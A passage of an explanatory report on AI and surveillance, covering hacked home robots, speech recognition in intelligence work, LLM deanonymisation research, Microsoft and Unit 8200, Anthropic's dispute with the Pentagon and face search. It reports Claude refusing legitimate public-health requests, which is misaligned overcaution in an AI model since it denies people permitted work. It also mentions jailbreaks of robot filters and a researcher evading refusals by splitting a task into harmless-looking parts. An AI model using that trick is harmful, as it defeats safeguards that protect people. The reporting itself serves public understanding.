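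Strangers have also broken into robots already on sale. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in 2024 that hackers had taken over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities. One owner in Minnesota found somebody using his robot's camera and controls. After he changed his password and restarted the machine, the hacker began shouting racist abuse at his family through it. Ecovacs thought the attacker had reused a password stolen elsewhere. A PIN was also supposed to protect the camera, but only the phone app checked it, so it could be bypassed, as researchers had already shown.

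A flaw on the maker's servers can expose every robot at once. In February 2026 *The Verge* reported on Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his DJI vacuum with a games controller. He discovered that DJI's servers also gave him access to nearly 7,000 other people's machines in 24 countries, including live video. DJI fixed the fault. If a foreign intelligence service had found it first, it could have seen into thousands of living rooms with less effort than hacking as many outdoor cameras one by one.

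The Chinese company Unitree sells some of the cheapest walking robots. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several of its robot dogs and humanoids. The flaw let anyone in range take full control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. In the same month Alias Robotics, a firm that sells security for robots, reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent data to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner. The data included battery and joint readings, which are of little interest in themselves, but an owner who doesn't know about a connection can't check what else is sent over it. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

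### Falls, pinches and bad instructions

Goldberg told CBS News that humanoids look nimble but are heavy. They can fall and hit someone while thrashing to get up, and their grippers can pinch anyone who tries to lift them. He would not want one near a baby. Tau's technicians watch for people who come too close and can make the robot lie down. 1X has given NEO a soft body and slow movements, which should make a collision less serious.

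There are no useful injury statistics for humanoids in homes, because so few homes have one. Barclays estimates that companies deployed 15,000 humanoids in 2025, 90 per cent of them in industry, which leaves about 1,500 for all other uses. In a lawsuit that year, the former head of product safety at Figure, an American maker of humanoids, alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one had gashed a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims. The historian Emily Kate Genatowski lived with a 60-kilogram humanoid for a year. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) reports that it broke her dishes and that no company would insure it. Insurers usually need a record of past claims to set a price, so the lack of data may have deterred them as much as any danger.

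Safety standards do not yet adequately cover household robots with legs. The international standards body ISO published rules for personal care robots in 2014. Engineers normally make a dangerous machine safe by cutting its power, but a robot that balances on two legs collapses without power, possibly onto the person they meant to protect. In 2025 ISO was still drafting a standard for robots that have to balance, and the draft covered industrial robots rather than household ones.

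A robot can also do harm by following an instruction it should have refused. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) points out that robots controlled by language models share those models' weaknesses. Researchers have got past the filters that are supposed to block dangerous commands. Filters that check only words can also miss a harmless-sounding instruction that is dangerous in a particular room. The paper's example is a robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. A physical limit on speed and grip strength is a better safeguard here, because it works whatever the robot has understood.

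### Robots with the police and the army

Police forces began using commercial walking robots well before households did. By late 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and armed police teams in the United States and Canada had Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, according to Bloomberg. Spot keeps its own balance and climbs stairs, while an officer steers it and watches through its cameras. In March 2024, the Massachusetts State Police sent one into a house where a man had been shooting at officers. The robot found him in the basement, and he shot it. Using the robot probably kept an officer from being shot, and does not seem to have left anyone worse off.

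Public opinion has limited some of these purchases. New York's police gave up their Spot in 2021 after residents objected, then bought two in 2023 under a new mayor. Chinese police have also tried humanoid robots, though mainly for publicity in one case in early 2025, when a robot made by EngineAI walked the streets of Shenzhen with officers, waving and shaking hands.

People can use robots to kill without AI. In 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to a remote-controlled bomb disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other makers promised in 2022 not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots, but that promise doesn't bind their customers. At a joint exercise with Cambodia in 2024, Chinese soldiers displayed a remote-controlled robot dog with a rifle on its back. Observers identified the robot as one of Unitree's,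 and Unitree said it did not sell to the military.

The United States has gone a little further with autonomy. Marines have tested Ghost Robotics robot dogs armed with a weapon system that can detect and track a target, while a person decides whether to fire. *Time* reported in March 2026 that the American company Foundation had sent two humanoid robots to Ukraine for reconnaissance trials. Armies already have cheap flying drones that are faster than anything on legs, so walking robots are likely to be most useful inside buildings and tunnels.

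In most of these cases a person was steering the robot. A state that relies on such machines therefore needs roughly as many operators as it has robots in use, and it still depends on their cooperation. Operators can refuse orders, as the East German border guards did in 1989, though they may be less likely to refuse from a safe distance.

### Could somebody hijack them all?

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, considers a different danger, in which an enemy takes over robots that the public already owns. Many robots of the same model share the same flaws. If somebody developed artificial general intelligence, which could do any intellectual task a person can, it could, according to the paper, find those flaws, take over robots in huge numbers and direct each one intelligently. In the paper's worst case, vehicles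 and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while hijacked cars block the emergency services. About a million people live or work in the area.

The middle of this argument assumes general intelligence. With only narrow AI, an attacker would need people to plan the operation and deal with surprises, and most robots now in homes could do little physical damage. But robots do share security flaws, as Azdoufal showed by accident, and crude commands sent to thousands of cars at once could do serious damage even if the cars had no intelligence.

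Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and say that ordinary security practice could handle much of the danger. They worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and powerful onboard computers. They recommend minimum security requirements, a ban on the riskiest combinations for civilian use, and designs that favour specialised robots over general ones. That last recommendation conflicts with what customers want, since humanoids appeal to them because one robot might do every chore. It also conflicts somewhat with privacy, because a robot with a weak onboard computer has to send its video elsewhere for processing.

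RAND's analysis is mainly about foreign enemies, and it leaves out the robots that states build for their own wars. Perlo and colleagues warn that, within a country, robots could make those in power less dependent on human workers and might even help somebody carry out a coup. Such robots would fill a gap in the case against releasing perception software, because they could arrest the dissidents that the software can only find.

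This danger depends on how many robots one person can supervise, and household robot companies are working to raise that number. Tau hopes to do without its technicians by about 2028 or 2029, although Goldberg thinks robots will need another decade before they can clean a home effectively. Physical Intelligence has already publicly released the weights of its robot models π0 and π0.5, so a government could adapt them without permission. It would first have to collect its own training data, because data on folding shirts teaches a robot very little about holding a person who is trying to get away.

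## Speech recognition and language models in intelligence work

In January 1980 the FBI recorded a man calling the Soviet embassy in Washington to arrange a visit, but could not identify him. Five years later, after a Soviet defector supplied some clues, staff at the National Security Agency listened to the recording and recognised a former colleague, Ronald Pelton. A jury convicted him of espionage in 1986. If the agency had voice samples from thousands of former employees, software could now compare such a recording with all of them in minutes.

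Spies have the same difficulty with phone calls that cities have with security video. Recording is cheap, but somebody has to listen.

### From a recorded call to a report

Suppose an intelligence service has recorded a four-minute call in Arabic and wants to know whether it matters. In the past, a linguist who knew the dialect would have listened to the call, worked out who was talking and written a few lines for an analyst. Software can now attempt each of these tasks.

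A speech recogniser cuts a recording of two speakers into short slices, measures the strength of the different pitches in each, and predicts the most likely words. Another program separates the speakers and reduces each voice to a voiceprint, a list of numbers much like a faceprint, which it compares with voices on file. A translation model then puts the text into the analyst's language.

Once the call is transcribed, the analyst can search it along with millions of others. A keyword search finds calls that contain a chosen word, while a search by meaning might match a query about buying explosives to a call in which the men mention only "the stuff for the garden". A language model can then summarise the call, or everything one of the men has said this year.

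The last step is to link the call to other records, such as the phone's movements, bank payments or border crossings. This can identify a caller who never gives his name. Earlier research found that four points of place and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Clerks and databases did this kind of matching long before AI, but transcription, voice recognition and translation needed a human listener. A call that nobody had listened to could not be searched or summarised.

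Governments did not have to wait for public products to use speech recognition in intelligence work. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which The Intercept published in 2015, describe NSA systems that were already turning calls into rough, searchable text in the mid-2000s. Newer models produce better transcripts in more languages and can also summarize them, and much smaller agencies can use these models. *MIT Technology Review* reported in December 2025 that Securus, which provides phone services to American prisons, had trained a language model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. Securus was testing software that looks for signs of planned crimes and passes suspicious calls to staff. Callers hear a warning that the prison records them, though relatives who want to talk to a prisoner have little choice but to accept being recorded.

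### How often the software is wrong

Engineers measure the accuracy of transcripts by word error rate. They count the words that the software got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words spoken. If the software transcribes "meet me at nine by the old mill" as "meet me at nine by the oil mill", one word in eight is wrong, so the rate is 12.5 per cent.

The rate depends heavily on who is speaking and how. Canary-Qwen, an open-weight model from Nvidia, had the best average score on a public ranking of English speech recognisers in mid-2025. In 2016 Microsoft researchers measured how well professional transcribers coped with phone calls. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested five companies' products on interviews with Black and white Americans:

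| Speech | Who or what transcribed it | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly read audiobooks | Canary-Qwen, 2025 | 1.6% |
| Business meetings | Canary-Qwen, 2025 | 10.2% |
| Phone calls between strangers | Professional transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% |
| Phone calls between friends and relatives | Professional transcribers, 2016 | 11.3% |
| Interviews with white Americans | Average of five products, 2020 | 19% |
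| Interviews with Black Americans | Average of five products, 2020 | 35% |

The rows come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the transcribers' results show that intercepted calls are hard even for people, because friends mumble, interrupt and leave things out. Koenecke's team traced the racial gap mainly to how the products handled the sound of Black speakers' English, rather than its grammar or vocabulary. The products have improved since 2020, but an agency that monitors people with unusual accents should still expect worse transcripts than the headline figures suggest.

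Coverage of less common languages has grown quickly. In November 2025 Meta released an open-weight recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, and reported that it got fewer than 10 per cent of characters wrong in 78 per cent of them. If a tenth of the characters were wrong at random, a five-letter word would be fully correct only 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5). Such a transcript may be good enough to find calls about a topic, but its wording should not be the basis for an arrest.

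Invented text is more dangerous than garbled text because it reads smoothly. In 2024 Koenecke and others found that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper made up whole phrases or sentences in about 1 per cent of the recordings they tested. More than a third of the inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence nobody had mentioned. Long pauses seemed to make the problem worse.

Voice matching produces many false matches when it is used to search large numbers of calls. A widely used system from 2020 reached an error rate of 0.87 per cent on recordings of celebrities, at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common. At that setting, a search for one man's voice through a million calls by other people would produce about 8,700 false matches. An agency can choose a stricter setting, but it will then miss more of the calls it wants.

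Translation adds errors of its own. In 2021 American researchers had native speakers check Google Translate's versions of hospital discharge instructions. The translations kept the meaning 94 per cent of the time in Spanish and 55 per cent in Armenian. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker. He had posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the Arabic for "good morning", which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". According to *Haaretz*, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police released him after a few hours. Any Arabic speaker could have caught the mistake, but agencies buy translation software largely to reduce the number of Arabic speakers they need.

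### Captions, dictation and cloned voices

The public benefits are large. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 430 million people have hearing loss that needs treatment or support, and a phone can now caption conversations for them as they happen. Dictation helps people who can't use a keyboard and saves time for others. In a 2016 Stanford experiment, people entered short English messages on a phone about three times as fast by speaking as by typing. Doctors have begun to use software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. In a 2025 trial with 238 doctors in California, one product reduced the time spent on each note by about a tenth, and another made no significant difference.

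Some of the greatest benefits go to people whose speech others struggle to understand. Google researchers reported in 2021 that recognisers adapted to individual speakers with speech impairments understood short phrases better than human listeners did. Casey Harrell, an American with motor neurone disease, can hardly speak. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that a brain implant could identify the words he was trying to say with about 97 per cent accuracy. A computer then spoke them in a copy of his old voice, made from recordings.

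Criminals use the same cloning technique to impersonate a relative in trouble or a boss who needs a payment. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with imitations of his colleagues. The FBI's complaint centre received reports of about $893 million in losses from scams involving AI in 2025. That total includes scams that used fake pictures and text as well as voices, and many victims never find out whether a voice was real. Criminals can do this without cameras, warrants or police, and a family can defeat much of it by hanging up and ringing back on a known number.

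### Identifying anonymous authors

Language models also make it quicker to find out who wrote something. People who post under a false name often reveal their city, job and hobbies over the years. An investigator could always piece these together, but it took hours, so it was rarely worth doing.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could do an investigator's work of identifying the people behind anonymous accounts. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They had a language model summarise each user's posts and remove names, handles and other direct identifiers, then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases, or 67 per cent, and the wrong person in 25. In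 nearly all the others it declined to guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Those users had not been trying to hide. A harder test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, had published after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It offered 11 names, and the researchers judged nine of them correct, though they could not be certain.

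For larger searches, the team built a method that matches two collections of profiles in four steps. A language model extracts facts and habits from each person's posts. The software converts these into lists of numbers and finds the closest candidates. A stronger model then compares the best candidates in detail, and the software scores its confidence in each match so that the user can discard weak ones. When the team required 99 per cent of its matches to be correct, the method linked 45.1 per cent of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile. An older technique without language models linked 0.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from the detailed comparison, without which the method linked only 4.4 per cent.

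The method did much worse when people revealed less about themselves. When the team tried to match Reddit users across different film discussion groups, it found only 2.8 per cent of them at the same level of accuracy. Every account in the main tests also had a true match in the pool, whereas a police force might be looking for a dissident who has no LinkedIn profile.

Lermen and colleagues expect their agent's success rate to fall outside the laboratory, but they see no reason why a careful attacker would make more wrong guesses there. If they are right, a government that ran the agent on 10,000 anonymous critics would spend $10,000 to $40,000 and, at the agent's rate of 25 errors in 338 attempts, accuse the wrong person in roughly 740 cases. A democratic police force would need officers to check each name, but a government that mainly wanted to frighten its critics might skip this step.

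Safeguards in commercial models provide some protection, since the agent sometimes refused to help identify the scientists. But an earlier researcher got past such refusals by splitting the job into tasks that each looked harmless. Writers can't do much to protect themselves either. They can disguise their style, as the forum commenter does by using uncharacteristic phrases, but this helps little against software that also looks for their employer, home town and research topic.

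### Unit 8200 and Microsoft

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's surveillance agency. According to Davies and Abraham (2025), its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a plan to give the unit a separate area in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Their account appeared in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, an August investigation for *The Guardian* with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. They reported that from 2022 the unit used this area to store recordings of millions of mobile phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

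Israel has long intercepted Palestinian calls, because it controls much of the telephone infrastructure. Before the move to Azure, the unit had to choose whom to record because, according to the investigation, its own servers lacked the storage and computing power to keep everybody's calls. By July 2025 the unit had about 11,500 terabytes, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio, in Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands and Ireland.

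Intelligence sources described the ambition as "a million calls an hour". If each call lasted three minutes, the unit would have needed 50,000 people listening at any moment to hear them all. The archive made this unnecessary, because an officer who became interested in somebody could go back and listen to that person's earlier calls. As with Flock's number plate records, the police or army could choose a suspect after the data had been collected.

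The sources said officers used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza, partly by examining calls made by people near a target. Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) also lists blackmail, detention and justifying killings afterwards among the reported uses. These claims rest on anonymous sources. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had stored or processed data for it, but Microsoft's findings later partly contradicted this denial.

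It is less clear how much of the listening was done by software than how much the unit stored. The investigation described an older system that gave every text message a risk score based on suspicious words. In March 2025 the same outlets had reported that Unit 8200 was training its own language model on intercepted Arabic, to answer questions about the people it monitored. Public models were poor at the spoken dialects, and the internet does not contain enough transcripts of private calls to train them, but the unit already had that data. A released model would have been less useful to Israel for this purpose than its own archive.

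In May 2025, after earlier press reports and protests by its own staff, Microsoft said a first inquiry had found no evidence that its products had helped to harm people in Gaza. On August 15, nine days after the *Guardian* report, Microsoft (2025) opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling. It pointed out that its standard terms prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

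On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services, including some cloud storage and AI services, to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The review had found evidence for parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft relied on its own business records, such as accounts and emails, and did not look at the ministry's files because it promises its customers privacy.

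By then the archive had lost most of its secrecy, but its data was probably safe. *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud. Davies and Abraham's *Israel/OPT* (2025) describes the decision as ending the military's access to technology that ran the surveillance system, but it ended access only to Microsoft's technology. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes.

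The Irish Council for Civil Liberties later complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees Microsoft because the company's European headquarters are there. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the complaint accuses Microsoft of facilitating war crimes and of obscuring evidence of illegal data processing. A regulator can demand documents that a newspaper can't, so the complaint may eventually establish what the unit stored, but it will not bring the recordings back under anyone's control.

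### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Microsoft enforced its terms after a customer had broken them, while Anthropic tried to settle the terms beforehand. Claude is a general-purpose model, but much of the surveillance in dispute would consist of reading and summarising, which a narrower tool could also do.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI picks a target and launches a strike by itself. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

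The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes emails in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also wrote that it might gather more about Americans than the official using it intended, and that existing law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind. The last point matters most here because a shortage of staff used to protect people from surveillance, and a promise to stay within the law does not replace that protection.

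The Pentagon answered that a private company should not decide how an elected government defends the country. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said other vendors had not raised such concerns and would never have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

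Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March. The Pentagon's technology chief gave departments 180 days to remove Claude.

In a four-page memo making the case for the designation, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could phone them for an exception to the limits, which would be a poor arrangement in a crisis. Finally, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies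 from press reports as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

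On September 25, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Its decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended partly on the wording of a 2018 law. The law that Lin applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and these had sometimes stopped government users from completing a task. The majority held that this was enough under the 2018 law, whatever the motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic would shape each of them in training.

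That reasoning has some merit, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version before approving it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why this was inadequate. The majority's reasoning would also apply to any company that trains its model to refuse some requests. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law was aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling gives the government a way to coerce its suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

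The difference between the two laws explains only part of the conflict. Lin found that the designation was retaliation for speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The two courts also disagreed about whether the government could act first and hear Anthropic's side later. For now both rulings stand, so one designation is void and the other is in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

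### What each company could prevent

Anthropic's best evidence in court showed that it could not interfere with Claude on the Pentagon's systems, which also meant it could not enforce its ban on surveillance there. Lin's order describes that ban as purely contractual. If an official had used Claude to sort through millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic could probably have learned of it only from a whistleblower or a journalist.

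Training is the exception, because a model trained to refuse does so whether or not anyone is monitoring it. But training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 Claude refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had to adjust the arrangement. Surveillance is harder to refuse reliably than a request about germs, because summarising one message looks the same whether the user has ten messages or ten million.

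Microsoft owned the computers that Unit 8200 used, and the unit's services stopped when the company disabled them. But Microsoft had promised not to read its customer's files, so it did not know what they contained. It supplied the storage for about three years and acted only after news reports about the contents prompted it to. Those reports also gave Unit 8200 time to move the data.

Neither refusal left the government without a supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and said it contained safeguards, which Amodei dismissed to his staff as "safety theater". Unit 8200 reportedly had Amazon as another supplier. A state could also run an open model, with no supplier to object. A company's refusal therefore seems to cause delay, expense and publicity. These can matter, especially when a government has to explain itself to voters, but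 they protect people less than a law that binds the agency regardless of the software it uses.

The financial consequences of refusing also differed. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli ministry. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Other companies will have noticed, and the next one may not ask for limits.

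### Officials who use ordinary chatbots

A provider knows much more when officials use its public chatbot, because their requests pass through its computers. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to correct code and write sales material for software that monitors social media. The software was supposed to find posts about protests in Western countries and send reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI saw no sign that the software ran on OpenAI's models, and it appeared to use Llama, an open-weight model from Meta.

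In October 2025 OpenAI described more such accounts, some of which it suspected of links to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help writing a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and other people it considered "high-risk". Another wanted plans for a tool to scan X, Facebook and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI banned these accounts too, and said it had no evidence that anyone had built either system.

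OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't check who the users were. The reports also cover only people careless enough to say what they were doing. The purpose of the proposal for tracking Uyghurs was obvious from its subject, but an official who asked for help matching two tables of names and dates would have looked like any other office worker.

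## Face search: held back by some companies, sold by others

In 2011 Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a technology conference that the company had built software to identify strangers from photographs and decided not to release it. He said it was the only technology he knew of that Google had built and then stopped. Today anyone can subscribe to a face search service online for about $30 a month, and American immigration agents have face search on their phones. What happened in between is the best available test of whether a company can keep a narrow AI tool from becoming available by withholding its own version.

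### How a face search works

The software finds the face in a photograph, then rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network converts the face into a faceprint, as Ring's software does. The software then compares this faceprint with every one in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. A police database may hold millions of faceprints.

*Face Recognition* (Grother 2026), a talk by a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests such software, describes two ways to use similarity scores. An automatic system, such as an airport gate, names a person only if the score is above a threshold. In an investigation, the police can set the threshold to zero. The software then always lists the most similar faces in order, even if the culprit has never been in the database, and a person decides whether any of them is right.

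NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that a similarity score is not a probability. A score of 0.9 does not mean the match is 90 per cent likely to be correct, and each developer uses a different scale.

### How often it is wrong

With good photographs, the best software makes very few mistakes. According to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found when set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 searches for people not in the database. The software is still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-American supplier, says its latest entry made over 40 per cent fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photographs to pictures taken at the border.

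Grother tested the software by putting a 2004 portrait of himself into a database of photos of 12 million other people, then searching for it with other pictures of himself. In the 2026 version of this test, programs ranked the portrait first even when the search picture showed him in full profile or was taken 17 years later. With a few of the search pictures, nearly all of the programs still failed.

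Poor pictures cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows an example in which a face only 32 pixels wide and 24 high got a high match score against a different person. Turning the head away from the camera also raises both kinds of error. A security camera high on a wall often produces small, tilted faces, so its results will be worse than those from passport photographs.

The rate of false matches also varies between groups of people, even when the pictures are excellent. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* suggests that one cause is that developers train their programs on too few pictures of some groups. In 2019 NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The gap now depends greatly on the program. In one of NIST's recent examples, a program falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as eastern European women, and West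 African women about 19 times as often. With another program, no group had more than three times the rate of eastern European women.

Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the database contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances of a lookalike. If false matches mostly occur within a group, the software was about 60 times as likely to confuse any two East Asian women as any two eastern European women. The same correction raises the West African figure from 19 to about 50, because the database had only 10,675 West African women. A city that used this program would therefore get most of its false matches from a few groups, and more so if those groups made up most of its watchlist.

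### A million faces a day

Even a small error rate matters when the police scan a crowd. Suppose a city's cameras check a million faces a day against a watchlist, and ten people on the list walk past. Suppose also that the software spots all ten. The share of alerts that are wrong then depends on how often it raises a false alarm for everyone else:

| False alarms per face scanned | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are wrong |
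|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The first row uses the false alarm rate at which NEC's software did so well. At 15 minutes each, as in the earlier camera example, the thousand false alerts would take 250 officer-hours a day. The city could raise the threshold to reach a lower row, but it would then miss some of the ten.

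The length of the watchlist affects the number of false alerts as much as the software does. For programs that compare a face with each entry in turn, NIST's rule of thumb is that the false alarm rate roughly equals the number of people in the database multiplied by the chance of a false match between any two people. If that chance is 1 in 100 million and cameras scan a million faces a day, a list of 1,000 people produces about ten false alerts a day, and a list of a million people produces about 10,000. Police can therefore reduce false alerts by shortening the list.

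In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces from its camera vans and reported ten false alerts, or about one for every 310,000 faces. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The system helped the force make 962 arrests. False alerts were a small share of all alerts partly because so many wanted people walked past, at least 300 for every million faces. At the same error rate, a search for only ten people among a million would produce about three false alerts, roughly a quarter of all alerts.

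### Google stops and others start

Other people could already do some of what Google withheld. In 2011 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University photographed 93 students on campus with a webcam and compared the pictures with Facebook profiles, using face recognition software that anyone could license. They identified about a third of the students. Google bought the software's maker that summer. Google later let users of its social network turn on face recognition among people they knew, but it held back the search for strangers.

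The first popular service for identifying strangers was FindFace, which the Russian company NTechLab launched in February 2016. It matched a photograph to profiles on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. PimEyes started in Poland in 2017 and searches pictures from the open web. It tells customers to search only for themselves, but it has no reliable way to check whose face they upload. Grother's talk mentions two similar sites, Eyematch.ai and Lenso.ai.

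Clearview AI, an American company founded in the same year as PimEyes, copied pictures from Facebook, YouTube and millions of other sites and sold searches to the police. Meanwhile, in December 2018, Google said its cloud division would not offer a general face recognition service until it had worked through questions of technology and policy. When *The New York Times* exposed Clearview in January 2020, the company had three billion pictures and said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its service in the past year. Google, Facebook and others demanded that it stop taking pictures from their sites. Clearview kept collecting pictures, and by 2024 it advertised more than 50 billion.

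Clearview could build its face search without Google's software because it needed only published research, a modest amount of money and pictures that people had posted for their friends, none of which Google could withhold.

### The promises of June 2020

A second round of restraint came after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Within four days in June 2020, IBM left the general face recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress passed a law regulating it. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely, and Microsoft tightened its ban in 2024.

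These promises had little effect on the police, because most departments bought face recognition from specialists such as NEC, IDEMIA and Clearview, which kept selling it. IBM's withdrawal also had limits. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office that would include face matching. IBM said the system was not the mass surveillance it had renounced.

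Some governments loosened their restrictions on the technology sooner. Virginia largely barred its local police from using face recognition in 2021 and let them resume under new rules in 2022. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, but kept limits on live tracking. A private charity in the city, Project NOLA, then ran its own face recognition cameras and sent alerts to officers' phones. The police chief paused the alerts in 2025, shortly before *The Washington Post* reported that they had contributed to dozens of arrests.

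### Smart glasses

Face search would be much more intrusive in a pair of glasses than on a website, because the wearer could identify people while looking at them. Meta, which owns Facebook, had the pictures and the engineers to build such glasses. By 2016 it had tested an app that let employees identify colleagues with a phone camera, but never released it. In 2021 it shut down face recognition on Facebook and said it would delete more than a billion people's faceprints.

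Two Harvard students showed in 2024 that Meta's decision did not protect people from its customers. Meta supplied only the camera, in a pair of Ray-Ban glasses that streamed video to a computer. The computer sent faces to PimEyes, used a language model to extract names from the results, and then looked up addresses and phone numbers. The students tried the system on strangers in the Boston subway and did not publish the code.

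Meta has since reconsidered. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add face recognition, called "Name Tag" internally, to its glasses, possibly that year. Meta was considering whether to identify only the wearer's contacts or also strangers with public accounts on its services, such as Instagram. It did not plan to let wearers look up everyone they met. An internal document from 2025 suggested launching when campaign groups would be busy with other concerns.

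### How much time restraint bought

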